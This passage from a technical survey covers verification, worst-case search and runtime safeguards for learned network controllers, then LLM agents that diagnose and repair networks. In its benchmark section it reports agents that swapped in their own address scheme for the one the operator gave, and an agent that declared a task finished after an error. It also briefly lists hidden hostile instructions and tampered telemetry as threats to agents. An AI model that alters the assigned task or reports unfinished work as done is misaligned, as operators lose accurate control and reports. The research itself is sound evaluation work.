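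Computing the disagreements for the Aurora experiments took 24,000 checks, all but 12 of which finished within 12 hours. A faster search without proofs underestimated the disagreement for 16 of 120 pairs of agents. Using this search with the usual removal rule still left only good agents, but using it with another rule left a bad one in. The exact calculation therefore made the method more reliable, though most of the benefit seems to come from comparing the agents, even inexactly.

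Agreement among the agents also doesn't guarantee that they are correct. The 16 agents had the same design and training environment, so they could all have learned the same mistake, and the method would then have kept it. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that they can't assure the correctness of the remaining agents. Someone also has to know in advance the range of inputs on which to compare the agents, and for Aurora that takes expertise in networking.

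### Canopy

In all of this work, verification comes after training, so a failed proof leaves engineers with a counterexample and a neural network that is hard to repair. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an attempt to build a requirement into training, using expert rules to discourage Aurora from continuously raising its rate and taking bandwidth from others. Canopy makes the verifier part of training. Yang and colleagues first presented Canopy under the name C3 and applied it to Orca, whose neural network multiplies Cubic's congestion window by a factor between one quarter and four.

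They chose two kinds of property. The performance property concerns queueing delay, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the resulting change in the window:

if recent delays are all between 0.75 and 1, then change in window ≤ 0

if recent delays are all between 0 and 0.25, then change in window ≥ 0

The robustness property is a response to Orca's sensitivity to small measurement errors. It requires that an error of up to 5% in the measured delay change the window by no more than 1%.

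At each training step, Canopy calculates a certificate for the current neural network:

1. It replaces the delay measurements with the full range in the property, such as 0 to 0.25. The other inputs, such as throughput and loss, keep the values just measured.
2. It cuts this range into five pieces and passes each through the neural network as an interval, as in the toy example.
3. It passes the resulting interval through Orca's formula to find every window that Orca might choose.
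4. It calculates what fraction of the possible outcomes the property allows.

Suppose delay is low, the last window was 100 packets and Cubic again proposes 100. If the neural network's output, a, lies between −0.1 and 0.3, the new window, 100 × 2^(2a), lies between 87 and 152 packets. The window could therefore shrink by up to 13 packets or grow by up to 52. The property forbids shrinking, so the certificate's score is the fraction of this range that the property allows, 52 / (13 + 52) = 0.8. A score of 1 proves that the property holds for those inputs.

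The project page, *Canopy*, calls this "quantitative certification". A plain yes or no would be a poor training signal, because early in training the answer would nearly always be no, and a small improvement would not change it. With the score, the neural network earns more for coming closer to a proof. Training maximizes

(1 − λ) × Orca's usual reward + λ × certificate score

with λ set to 0.25.

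### What Canopy gains and costs

Yang and colleagues compared Canopy with Orca on 18 artificial traces and 4 real ones, mostly from mobile networks. For the performance property, they could prove that Canopy would respond correctly to low delay at 62–71% of time steps and to high delay at 50–66%, depending on the type of trace and the length of the queue. Both results were at least 1.8 times as high as Orca's. They could prove the robustness property at 44–70% of time steps for Canopy, compared with less than 5% for Orca.

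The controller that Canopy produces provably satisfies its properties at only some steps. At the others it may still behave correctly, since interval bounds are loose, but nobody has proved it. Each certificate also covers only one decision, with most inputs fixed at their current values. The certificates therefore can't rule out that the controller will keep lowering its rate over many decisions, which would require a model of how the network path responds.

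Canopy's practical gains over Orca were clearer. Its 95th-percentile queueing delay was 7–38% lower with short queues and 29–78% lower with long ones. Its link utilization matched or slightly exceeded Orca's when queues were short, but was 7.5% lower on the real traces when they were long, because Canopy waited for the queue to drain before speeding up. When the measured delay had random errors of up to 5%, Orca's utilization fell by as much as 18%, while that of the Canopy version trained for robustness fell by at most 2%.

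Training ran at 6.2 rounds per second, nearly five times slower than Orca's 29.6. Using ten pieces instead of five gave more precise certificates but cut the speed to 3.4. Raising the weight λ from 0.25 to 0.75 reduced delays by another 42% but lowered link use by about 10%.

When the team trained Orca in the usual way, its reward rose while its certificate score fell, so it was getting better on average but becoming less likely to satisfy the performance property. A developer who watched only the reward would have missed the second change.

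### Objections and replies

These proofs cover the neural network but not the network path, with its queues and other senders. whiRL partly addresses this limitation by allowing almost any new measurement to follow a decision in its model. A property that holds in the model therefore also holds on real paths, which produce only some of those measurements. However, a counterexample may involve a sequence of measurements that no real path would produce.

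A more serious problem is that a property applies only while its conditions hold. If the RTT rose from 20 to 200 milliseconds, as it did when Orca and Astraea were misled in the laboratory, Aurora's latency ratio would be 10, far above the limit of 1.01, and the proof that Aurora will raise its rate would no longer apply. None of these properties concerns fairness either, so a controller could satisfy them all and still take most of a link's capacity from other people's traffic.

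Someone also has to choose the properties and their limits. Eliyahu and colleagues call their limits "fairly ad hoc", and a property that covers only delay variation of up to 1% would rarely apply on a path where delay normally varies by 2%. whiRL 2.0 can help by searching for the limit at which a property stops holding, but it can't identify a requirement that nobody has thought of. A controller can also satisfy a few requirements and still perform badly. For example, a video player that always requested the lowest-quality version would pass any test for caution in poor conditions.

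Learned controllers often failed to satisfy even these basic properties. A check that takes seconds or minutes can eliminate a bad controller before an expensive live trial, much as ReForge's checks reject faulty rules. Controllers that pass still need the live trial to measure their performance.

Some of the failures may also be weak evidence about the original systems. Marabou couldn't handle the activation function in Aurora's neural network, so Eliyahu and colleagues substituted ReLU and retrained it. Pensieve and DeepRM normally choose at random according to the probabilities they calculate, but the team tested versions that always made the same choice in the same situation. Some systems also have separate rules that override unreasonable decisions. Designers could avoid part of this problem by using ReLU from the start, which seems to sacrifice little performance, since the retrained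 Aurora earned about the same reward as the original.

The size of the neural network is a harder limit. Aurora has 48 neurons and Pensieve has 384. The verifiers available in 2021 could handle tens of thousands at most, and far fewer when checking a property over several decisions.

Companies deploy hand-written algorithms without proofs, so demanding proofs of learned controllers may seem unfair. Arun, Arashloo and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior*, point out that hand-written algorithms have repeatedly behaved on real paths in ways that simulations had not shown. Their tool, CCAC, searches for network behavior that makes a given algorithm perform badly, and it found faults in some hand-written ones. It therefore examines how the path responds, which the proofs about Aurora mostly leave out.

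Aurora lacks Cubic's readable rules and long record on real networks, so an operator has more reason to want a proof before using Aurora, although hand-written algorithms like Cubic need checking too.

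## Searching for worst cases and guarding against them at run time

The proofs about Aurora covered only requirements that somebody had written down. Another way to find faults is to have a program invent network conditions, run the actual controller in them and keep those in which it performs badly. Such a search can reveal faults nobody thought of, but unlike a proof, it can't rule faults out.

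### Regret

The search needs a score to aim for, and the controller's own reward is a poor choice because some conditions defeat every algorithm. A program that looks for the lowest reward could simply return a link that loses every packet, as Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvNet*. Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019), in *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, had already proposed looking for conditions where an algorithm does badly although good performance is possible. Regret measures this:

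R(e) = J(best alternative; e) − J(controller; e)

Here e is a scenario, meaning a sequence of network conditions over time, and J is the total reward in that scenario. Suppose the reward is simply throughput in Mbps, and BBR and Cubic are the alternatives:

| Scenario | Learned controller | BBR | Cubic | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link slows to 0.5 Mbps | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| 100 Mbps link with occasional loss | 40 | 90 | 15 | 50 |

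A search for low reward would return the first scenario, where even a perfect controller would gain almost nothing, while a search for high regret would return the second, where BBR's result proves that the controller could have done much better. The regret search needs several alternatives for comparison, because the controller would look good in the second scenario if it were compared only with Cubic.

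### How REGUARD searches

Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, built such a search at Princeton University. Their system, REGUARD, also writes rules to correct the faults it finds. They applied it to Pensieve, Sage and Park, a learned load balancer that sends each arriving job to one of ten servers. The search has four steps:

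1. The operator sets limits on the scenarios, such as the highest link speed or loss rate, to exclude unrealistic ones.
2. An outer program builds a scenario one step at a time. For Sage, it chooses the link's bandwidth and sometimes its loss and delay. For Pensieve, it chooses the bandwidth for the next chunk, and for Park, the size and arrival time of the next job.
3. The controller and the alternatives run separately under identical conditions.
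4. The outer program receives the regret as its reward. It learns by RL, so over time it produces scenarios with higher regret.

Sage's alternatives are BBR, Cubic and NewReno. Each sender has its own copy of the emulated link, and at each step it earns

0.60 × rate + 0.25 × delay − 0.15 × loss

where rate is the share of the link's capacity in use, delay is the lowest possible RTT divided by the current one, and loss is the amount of lost data relative to capacity. A sender that fills the link without a queue or losses earns 0.85. The senders never share a link, and the score ignores fairness.

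Park's alternatives are three simple rules, such as choosing the server that would finish the job soonest. Pensieve's main alternative is a planner that is given the future bandwidth and tries every sequence of versions for the next few chunks. No real player has that information, so part of Pensieve's regret is unavoidable.

### What the guarantee covers

Hè and colleagues prove that

R(scenario found) ≥ R(worst scenario) − ε − δ

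where ε is how far the outer search falls short of the best result it could have found, and δ is how far the best alternative tested falls short of the best possible one in the worst scenario. If the worst regret is 0.60, ε is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, the scenario found has a regret of at least 0.45.

In practice nobody knows ε or δ, and Hè and colleagues do not claim that an RL search always keeps ε small. A large regret is still firm evidence of a fault, because a real alternative did better under the same conditions, but a small regret is much weaker evidence of safety, because the search may have missed a worse case.

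### From failures to rules

REGUARD next compares the controller's decisions with those of the alternative that did best. It marks a state as risky if the scenario's regret passes a threshold and the alternative did better from that state on. It labels each risky state "back off" or "push harder", or "abstain" if the right correction is unclear.

A rule learner then looks for simple conditions that predict these labels. One rule for Pensieve applies when the buffer and a recent throughput measurement are in the lowest 10% of their normal values, a recent download time is in the highest 5%, and the next chunk is large. REGUARD then limits Pensieve to bitrates below 0.75 Mbps and picks the one that Pensieve's neural network ranks highest. For Sage, a rule raises or lowers the neural network's output by a fixed step. If no rule applies, REGUARD leaves the controller's decision unchanged.

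REGUARD then searches for new failures in the protected controller, adds them to its examples and relearns all the rules. The alternatives run only during this preparation. During operation, the rules need a few comparisons per decision, and all three controllers stayed within their time limits.

### The faults REGUARD found

The first set of rules removed 85% of the performance gap for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park, on scenarios that had not contributed to the rules. New searches against the protected controllers also found smaller gaps:

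| Controller | Normal conditions | Worst cases, unprotected | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 1.7% | 63.8% | 15.3% | 3.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 33.5% | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Pensieve (QoE points) | 12 | 69,000 | 85 | 17 |

Hè and colleagues summarize the three controllers' initial losses as 43–64%. The higher figure is Sage's, and the lower comes from another test of Park, in which the gap was 43.5%. For Pensieve, they report logarithms, which correspond to the approximate values in the table.

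Pensieve's huge gap comes from very slow links. In the worst case, it requested the 4.3 Mbps version when bandwidth was 0.001 Mbps. At that speed, a four-second chunk takes almost five hours to download, and each second of stalling subtracts 4.3 points. Even the smallest version would take 20 minutes, so the total is a poor guide to ordinary viewing. But the underlying fault is plausible, because Pensieve kept requesting large chunks after several slow downloads.

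Sage's fault is more relevant to an operator. On a fast link with occasional packet loss, its throughput was 94% lower than BBR's. In another scenario, capacity fell from 150 to 5 Mbps, and Sage cut its window from 261 packets to 11. It recovered very slowly when capacity returned. After the longest low-capacity period, Sage's window took 1.85 seconds to pass 100 packets, while BBR's passed 1,000 within 0.95 seconds.

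In REGUARD's scenarios, Park sent 76.3% of all jobs to one slow server, even though at least one fast server was idle 98% of the time. Under normal workloads, it sent that server 5.6% of jobs. In one stretch dominated by small jobs, Park sent 97% of the smallest to slow servers, while the rule that picks the server that would finish a job earliest sent 81% of the same jobs to fast ones. REGUARD's correction reopens the fast servers when a small job arrives while the slow server is busy and a fast one has room.

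### Retraining as an alternative

The usual remedy for such faults is to continue training the controller on the difficult scenarios. Hè and colleagues tried several versions of this, and all of them closed less of the gap than the rules did. Some also widened the gap in normal conditions, by up to 24% for Pensieve, 81% for Park and about fifteenfold for Sage, while the rules narrowed it by 19–36%. Retraining caused the same problem in He and Liu's neural selector.

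Retraining worked better for Orca in *CCLab*, where Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) drew 20% of the training traces from difficult cases. Orca's use of the link rose from 85.5% to 91.7% on a difficult trace and hardly changed on ordinary ones. But when 80% of the training traces were difficult, Orca used only 34% of the link under randomly changing bandwidth, down from 96% before retraining.

### Are learned controllers more fragile?

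REGUARD's results cover only learned controllers, so they can't show whether hand-written ones are safer. The main purpose of *CCLab* was to put both kinds through the same tests. In each test, a program trained by RL varies the link's bandwidth between 1 and 96 Mbps while a congestion controller runs. A limit on the average size of the changes prevents constant jumps between the extremes.

The program's reward rises as the controller uses less of the link, but the program is penalized if the queueing delay falls below its usual level. Without this penalty, it could be rewarded when the controller was only making a harmless trade of speed for shorter queues. Chen and colleagues trained one such program against each of six controllers, kept the most damaging trace from each program, and ran all six controllers on every trace they kept.

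They measured how much link use each controller lost compared with random bandwidth changes under the same limits. Their results also allow a calculation of regret, here the largest gap between a controller and the best of the six on the same trace:

| Controller | Link use, random changes | Link use, worst trace | Loss (points) | Largest regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7% | 82.7% | 7 | 8 |
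| Orca (learned) | 95.6% | 83.5% | 12 | 10 |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | 17 | 42 |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 80.3% | 18 | 11 |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 75.7% | 19 | 15 |
| LP | 85.6% | 56.0% | 30 | 34 |

The two learned controllers lost the least. Measured by regret, however, Orca is barely ahead of Illinois, a heuristic that reacts to both loss and delay. LP did poorly partly because its designers wanted it to give way to other traffic.

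Chen and colleagues also corrupted one measurement, the lowest RTT, by up to 50% in either direction. BBR's link use fell by 15 percentage points, Vegas's by 11, Orca's by 8 and Canopy's by 3. With errors of up to 5%, only BBR's fell by more than one point. The researchers suggest that the learned controllers did better in the bandwidth tests because they adjust their windows more sharply and follow changes in capacity more closely.

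These tests favored Orca in one respect, because the link's own delay never changed and Orca could not react to a longer route as if it were congestion. It did so when Mazilu and colleagues varied the RTT, and Cubic outperformed it. Orca and Canopy both build on Cubic. Chen and colleagues did not test a controller such as Sage, whose neural network has no underlying heuristic, and they left BBR out of the bandwidth tests.

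AdvNet also tests hand-written algorithms, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combines and alters the most damaging scenarios found so far. Ahmed and colleagues found conditions in which throughput was below the available bandwidth by 41% for Reno, 46% for Cubic, 79% for BBR and 85% for Vegas. Sage's 64% falls within this range, although REGUARD used a different score and different limits. Each of the 17 algorithms in the Linux kernel did substantially worse than some other algorithm under at least one set of conditions.

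The evidence therefore doesn't show that learned controllers generally have worse worst cases than hand-written ones. Faults in hand-written controllers may still be easier to repair. In one of AdvNet's scenarios, delay dropped suddenly and new packets overtook old ones. BBR resent a packet that was only late, and a bug in Linux made the receiver keep requesting data it already had, until BBR stopped sending. Ahmed and colleagues used packet logs to trace this sequence, and AdvNet did not find the bug in a newer version of Linux.

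The CCLab results also show that an RL search can stop well short of the worst case. The program trained against Cubic reduced Cubic's link use to 86.8%, but the trace made for Vegas reduced it to 75.7%. Four of the six controllers did worst on a trace made for another controller. In REGUARD's guarantee, ε represents this search error.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

REGUARD's rules respond to states that resemble failures it has already found. An earlier proposal was to detect that conditions are unfamiliar and hand control to a fallback, whatever the cause. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Pensieve and used BBA as the fallback. They compared three warning signals:

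- **Unfamiliar measurements.** A statistical model learns the usual range of averages and fluctuations in throughput, and flags anything outside it.
- **Disagreement about the decision.** Five copies of Pensieve, which differ only in their random starting weights, each give a probability for every bitrate. The signal rises as these probabilities diverge.
- **Disagreement about the future.** Five neural networks estimate the total reward that Pensieve will earn from the current state. The signal rises as the estimates diverge.

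For both kinds of disagreement, the system discards the two outputs furthest from the average and compares the remaining three. For the reward estimates, the signal is

U = Σ |Vᵢ − V̄|

where Vᵢ is one estimate and V̄ is the average of the three. Estimates of 20, 21 and 22 give U = 2, while estimates of 5, 21 and 40 give U = 36. The system tracks how much U varies over the last five chunks and switches only after repeated warnings, so that one odd measurement doesn't trigger the fallback.

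Rotman and colleagues used two collections of recorded traces, from Norway and Belgium, and four artificial ones. They set the thresholds so that all three signals gave the same performance under familiar conditions. In all six tests where training and test traces came from the same collection, adding protection lowered Pensieve's score but left it above BBA's.

In the 30 tests with mismatched collections, where Pensieve usually did worse than BBA, all three signals improved Pensieve's average, median and worst scores. Flagging unfamiliar measurements raised the average and worst scores the most. Using disagreement about future reward gave the highest individual scores, because this signal could leave Pensieve in control when conditions were new but the estimates still agreed.

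Disagreement about the decision did much worse, averaging below a random choice of versions. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five copies had learned different but equally good strategies and so disagreed even under familiar conditions. The threshold then had to be so high that real trouble went undetected. Amir and colleagues had more success with disagreement among copies of Aurora, but they used it to discard bad copies before deployment, not to judge single decisions.

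### Switching too often or too late

A sensitive threshold loses the learned controller's advantage in harmless situations, while a tolerant one leaves the controller running too long. Lin and Dutta (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, note that an unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily lead to a safety violation. Their monitor for small race cars instead predicts collisions.

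Waiting can also make a detector act too late. The detector of unfamiliar measurements needed three warnings in a row, one per chunk. In the first section's example, the video stalls during a single download, so a detector that waits for two more chunks can shorten the trouble but can't prevent the first stall.

A fallback may have to act often. In a power-grid study, *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a conventional optimizer took over from an RL controller in 75.8% of test runs and removed 94% of the excess cost of breaking operating limits in critical states. With a more tolerant threshold, it took over in 61.5% of runs and removed 88%. Most runs needed the fallback at either threshold, so the learned controller may not have been worth having.

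### When the safeguard causes the failure

Rules and fallbacks can also be wrong. One REGUARD rule tells Sage to send more aggressively when loss is in the highest 5% of normal values, RTT is low and the delivery rate has fallen. This is sensible if the losses are random, but at a router with a very short queue, the same measurements can mean real congestion. whiRL's requirement for Aurora was to slow down under heavy loss with low delay. REGUARD's tests ignored fairness, so they would not have shown whether this rule takes bandwidth from other users.

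A fallback can also fail because it rarely runs. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019), by an Amazon engineer, explains why the company almost never uses fallbacks. One reason it gives is that a bug in fallback code can stay hidden for years, and by the time it appears, the engineers who wrote the code will probably have forgotten how it works. BBA is less prone to this problem than code written only for emergencies, because it can run a video service on its own. An operator could permanently assign it a small random share of sessions, which would exercise the fallback and show whether the learned controller still outperforms it.

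Automatic protection can remove too much capacity at once. During the AWS outage of October 2025, failing health checks led to connection errors at load balancers, the devices that spread traffic over many servers. AWS's remedy, quoted in InfoQ (2025), limits how much capacity one load balancer may remove when failed checks trigger a switch to other data centres. Compira's fixed bounds on its tuner and REGUARD's small steps for Sage similarly limit the damage from one wrong correction, but they don't prevent thousands of senders from making the same correction at the same time.

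Adding a fallback also does not give a controller a mathematical guarantee. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes operational safeguards from methods with a proved limit on losses, and recommends reporting how often a safeguard intervenes alongside the system's performance. Without that figure, readers could credit the controller with a high score that came mostly from the fallback.

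## Language-model agents that diagnose and change networks

Each learned controller described so far makes one kind of decision, such as a sending rate or a video version, from a fixed set of measurements. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools. In a network, those tools can include any command an engineer could type. Each step takes seconds or longer, so an agent can't replace Cubic or Pensieve. The survey *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) places agents in slower work, such as interpreting an operator's request, combining evidence from logs and planning a change. Language models are far too large for the kind of proof that researchers attempted for Aurora's 48 neurons, so engineers have to check what an agent does to the network instead.

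### One fault from alarm to repair

Routers tell one another which addresses they can reach, and they use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to do this between separately run networks. Each of these networks has a number. Suppose an engineer has entered the wrong number for a neighbouring network on router A. Router A and its neighbour, router B, then refuse to exchange routes, and an office behind A loses its connection to a data centre behind B. An agent could handle the fault like this:

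| Step | What happens | Does the agent advise or act? |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Monitoring software reports that the office can't reach the data centre | Neither |
| Read telemetry | The agent retrieves logs, link states and recent changes | Only reads |
| Form a hypothesis | The cable works but A has no routes from B, so the agent suspects BGP | Advises |
| Run commands | The agent lists A's BGP neighbours and finds the wrong number | Only reads |
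| Propose a change | The agent drafts a one-line correction | Advises |
| Check and approve | A program tests the draft against the operator's rules, and a person approves it | Neither |
| Apply the change | The agent, or an existing management system, sends the correction to A | Acts, if it has permission |
| Check the result | The agent tests the connection again, and restores the old setting if something else broke | Reads, and may act again |

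Telemetry means the measurements and logs that devices send to the operator. At each step, ordinary software gives the language model the goal, a list of available tools and the results so far. The model outputs its reasoning and a request to use a tool. The software runs the tool, adds the output to the results and starts the next step. The model's parameters don't change during this process, so it doesn't learn from the network by trial and error as Pensieve did in its simulator.

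An agent that stops after the fifth step is only an adviser, even if it has used many tools. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support giving agents direct authority over the whole process. *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026) similarly calls for people to review an agent's recommendations before anyone applies them.

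### Alibaba's BiAn

The best-documented production system covers the diagnostic steps. Alibaba Cloud runs 87 data centres in 29 regions. In a typical week, automatic rules fix 2,377 anomalies in its network, and on-call engineers have to investigate another 202. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks*, describe BiAn, which helps those engineers find the faulty device. One incident produces 26 megabytes of alerts on average and sometimes more than a gigabyte, far more than anyone can read in time. BiAn works through them in stages:

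1. Existing monitoring software selects about six suspect devices.
2. A language model summarizes the alerts for each device, separately for each of 11 monitoring tools.
3. The model checks the summaries for seven kinds of trouble, such as congestion or a connection that keeps going up and down.
4. It compares the devices and gives each a score for how likely it is to be the cause.
5. If no device clearly stands out, the model scores the leading suspects again, this time with a map of their connections and a timeline of events. It does this three times, and BiAn averages each device's rank.

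Averaging ranks limits the effect of one odd answer. Suppose device A scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 in the three runs, and device B scores 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. B has the higher average score, but A has the better average rank because it came first twice, so BiAn puts A at the top.

Wang and colleagues give the log of an incident from before BiAn was introduced. Heavy packet loss began in a data centre at 1:08 a.m., and alerts arrived from several routers. Engineers first suspected a software update but ruled it out ten minutes into the incident. They took more than 18 minutes to identify the faulty router, then less than four more to confirm the fault and isolate the router. When the team replayed the alerts, BiAn identified the same router in 28 seconds. It would have saved less than the full 18 minutes during the incident, because some of the alerts took several minutes to appear.

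On 357 real incidents from 17 months, BiAn ranked the faulty device first 95.5% of the time, compared with 86.3% for an existing tool that picks the device with the most alerts. BiAn's accuracy fell below 90% in high-risk incidents, where many things go wrong at once. The 357 incidents are also a small selection from the roughly 15,000 that Alibaba's engineers would have handled in that time, at about 200 a week. The team chose non-trivial incidents for which engineers had agreed on the faulty device.

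To measure the time saved, the researchers had additional engineers investigate live incidents with BiAn while the on-call team worked without it. BiAn cut the time to find the cause by 20.5% on average and by 55.2% in high-risk incidents. The researchers tried to match the two groups by experience but could not make the comparison completely fair.

Engineers still decide what to do about the fault. If BiAn's accuracy held for all 202 weekly incidents and a program isolated the top-ranked device each time, it would isolate the wrong one about nine times a week. Wang and colleagues consider most such mistakes tolerable, but an engineer with a ranked list can often avoid them, because the faulty device was among BiAn's top three in 99.3% of cases. BiAn assumes that a single device is at fault, doesn't yet handle faults in the links between devices, and can't find problems that trigger no alerts.

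Each of BiAn's agents has a fixed task based on how the team's engineers work. In an early design, the agents planned their own analysis, but they often repeated the same actions, failed to stop or collected so much text that their performance fell. The choice of language model mattered much less than the design, since five models from 2024 all scored between 93.2% and 95.7% with the same design. Current models may do better on the hardest cases.

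### Other systems in use

Meta's Confucius handles a wider range of tasks. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* that it had been in operation for two years and supported more than 60 applications. Confucius turns an engineer's request into a graph of steps, some of which wait for the results of others, and carries them out with Meta's existing management tools. It validates the plan before any step that may change the network. Confucius has a longer operating record than BiAn, but the number of applications shows how widely Meta's engineers use it, not how often it is right or how much time it saves.

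When thousands of cloud users lose service at once, the agent described in *Aloha* helps engineers at Microsoft find what the affected machines have in common. Microsoft has tried it on real failures, with engineers in charge. These failures can come from any part of the cloud, not only the network.

Outside the large cloud companies, more than 100 engineers used a chatbot while building and running a large demonstration network. According to *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), users rated 68.1% of its answers positively, and 85.1% of the commands it issued had no syntax errors. The second figure is weak evidence that its repairs were correct, because a command without syntax errors can still do the wrong thing. The chatbot used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and newer models would probably make fewer syntax errors.

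### Tests of configuration

Companies rarely let an untested agent change a live network, so researchers test agents in emulators. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 480 tasks, made by varying the addresses and other details in 96 kinds of configuration task. In one task, the agent has to make traffic for certain addresses take a particular path. The agent has 20 turns, in which it can read a router's configuration, change it, run diagnostic commands, wait, or declare the task finished. Hidden tests then check how the network behaves, because many different configurations can be correct.

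These were the shares of tasks in which every hidden test passed:

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| qwen3-8B | 4.6% | 9.4% |
| qwen3-32B | 23.3% | 42.1% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 65.6% | 79.4% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 85.2% | 73.8% |

The best setting passed 96.1% of the individual tests on average but completed only 85.2% of the tasks. The lower figure matters more to an operator, since a network with one missing route fails the users who need that route. The comparison doesn't include the leading closed models, so it gives a minimum for what agents could do in August 2026.

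Liu and colleagues sorted the failures into four kinds:

- **Missing knowledge.** One agent tried to combine several routes into one with a method that belongs to other protocols, and disturbed settings that had been correct.
- **Endless checking.** Another repeatedly inspected BGP connections without ever setting up all the ones the task required.
- **Giving up early.** Extended reasoning made deepseek-v4-pro worse mainly because it sometimes requested several actions in one turn, which the interface doesn't allow. After the error message, it declared the task finished instead of trying again.
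- **Changing the task.** One agent replaced the addresses it had been given with a scheme of its own. The new configuration was consistent, but it was not the one the operator had asked for.

Only the first of these is a lack of networking knowledge. A simple program could catch the last kind by rejecting any change to an address the operator has fixed, as Liu and colleagues suggest. Agents also seem to do better when they check more themselves, up to a point. The DeepSeek agents spent more than half of their actions on diagnostic commands, while the weakest model mostly kept changing the configuration.

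The networks in these tasks are small. *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) tested four agents, which solved basic tasks but became incoherent on expert-level ones.

### Tests of repair

Repairing a large network is harder than configuring a small one because the agent first has to find the fault. Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, used 231 faulty networks from Cornetto, a collection introduced in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026). The largest has 754 routers, and the configurations are up to 200,000 lines long. The faults affect less than 1% of the lines on average but can break up to half of the network's requirements, such as "router A must be able to reach these addresses".

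The score counts the requirements that a repair restores, leaves broken or newly breaks:

fix score = restored / (restored + still broken + newly broken)

regression rate = newly broken / (restored + still broken + newly broken)

If ten requirements are broken and the agent restores six but breaks two others, the fix score is 6/12, or 50%, and the regression rate is 2/12, or 17%. Averaged over four models, agents that could look up files and edit them step by step had a fix score 12 percentage points higher and a regression rate 17 points lower than the same models answering in one go.

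Asadli and colleagues then gave the agents a verifier, a program that computes how traffic would flow under a proposed configuration. An agent could use it as often as its 30 steps allowed:

| Agent | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no verifier | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini with verifier | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 mini with verifier and all files supplied at the start | 49.1% | 1.3% |
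| Qwen3.5-9B, no verifier | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with verifier | 20.0% | 2.9% |

The verifier reduced new damage for both models, but it lowered GPT-5 mini's fix score. Asadli and colleagues suspect that the model edited more cautiously. Because the verifier checks the network rather than the language model, its results don't depend on how the agent reached its answer, which makes it useful for models that nobody can verify directly. The verifier misses temporary disruption and slow performance. All the models tested were small or already ageing, so the scores probably understate what larger current models can do.

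### What the agent may type

The interface an agent uses to change a network can matter as much as the model. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on the same job through two interfaces. The agent had to add two sites to a customer's 25-site private network, move two others and remove one, while other customers' services kept running. Through the first interface, it could type any command on a router. Through the second, it filled in a structured request, and existing software made the changes on all routers, checked them and reversed them if something failed.

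With free commands, the agent failed in all six runs. Each time, it built about 85% of the required connections before reaching its 40-step limit. With structured requests, it succeeded in all six runs, usually in about three steps and with a ninth of the text processing. Engineers had already solved much of the problem when they wrote the software that handles these requests. That software can do only what they anticipated, so an unusual fault might still need free commands.

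No run through either interface damaged another customer's service, even when the team deliberately caused packet loss or cut off devices. Bracciale and colleagues attribute this to the network's strict separation of customers and to agents that gave up instead of doing harm. The sample is far too small to show that damage is rare. If none of n runs causes damage, the true rate is probably below 3/n, so the structured interface's ten runs only put its rate below about 30%. The operators' usual standard is closer to one in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 runs without damage to confirm.

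### False evidence

Most tests give the agent accurate information about a real fault. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) points out that such tests can't show whether an agent will report a fault in a healthy network or agree with a user who blames the wrong device. Both situations are common, because many alarms are false and many users guess at the cause.

Attackers may also falsify the data an agent relies on. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) lists tampered telemetry and hostile instructions hidden in text the agent reads among the main threats to agents. An agent that trusts a false measurement could identify the wrong device as faulty and then try to repair it. Learned controllers have a similar weakness. Small errors in Orca's delay measurements, for example, made it leave a link idle. But an agent with broad permissions can respond to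 a wrong measurement with a much wider range of wrong actions.

Bilal and colleagues surveyed 185 publications and standards. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that retrieve information or diagnose faults with tools, and much less for agents that change configurations or run without supervision. They also warn against using evidence for one claim to support another. A verifier that works well for engineers may justify adding a check, but it doesn't show that an agent has used that check successfully. Similarly, a high benchmark score doesn't show that an agent is safe to deploy.

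### Why local success is not enough

Large networks often have several administrators, each responsible for a part. Giving one agent control of everything would remove the boundaries between them and allow a single mistake to spread, so companies may assign an agent to each part. But then no agent can see whether the whole network works. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) presents EvidenceNet, a system that addresses this problem.

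Suppose routers A and B from the earlier example each have their own agent. A's agent corrects the neighbour's number, A accepts the command, and the agent reports success. If B has a mistake of its own, the connection still fails. If B is correct, it may connect to A but filter out the office's addresses, so A's routes go no further than B. In both cases A's agent has done its job, but the office's connection through A still doesn't work. If someone then removes a backup connection because they think the repair is complete, the office goes offline.

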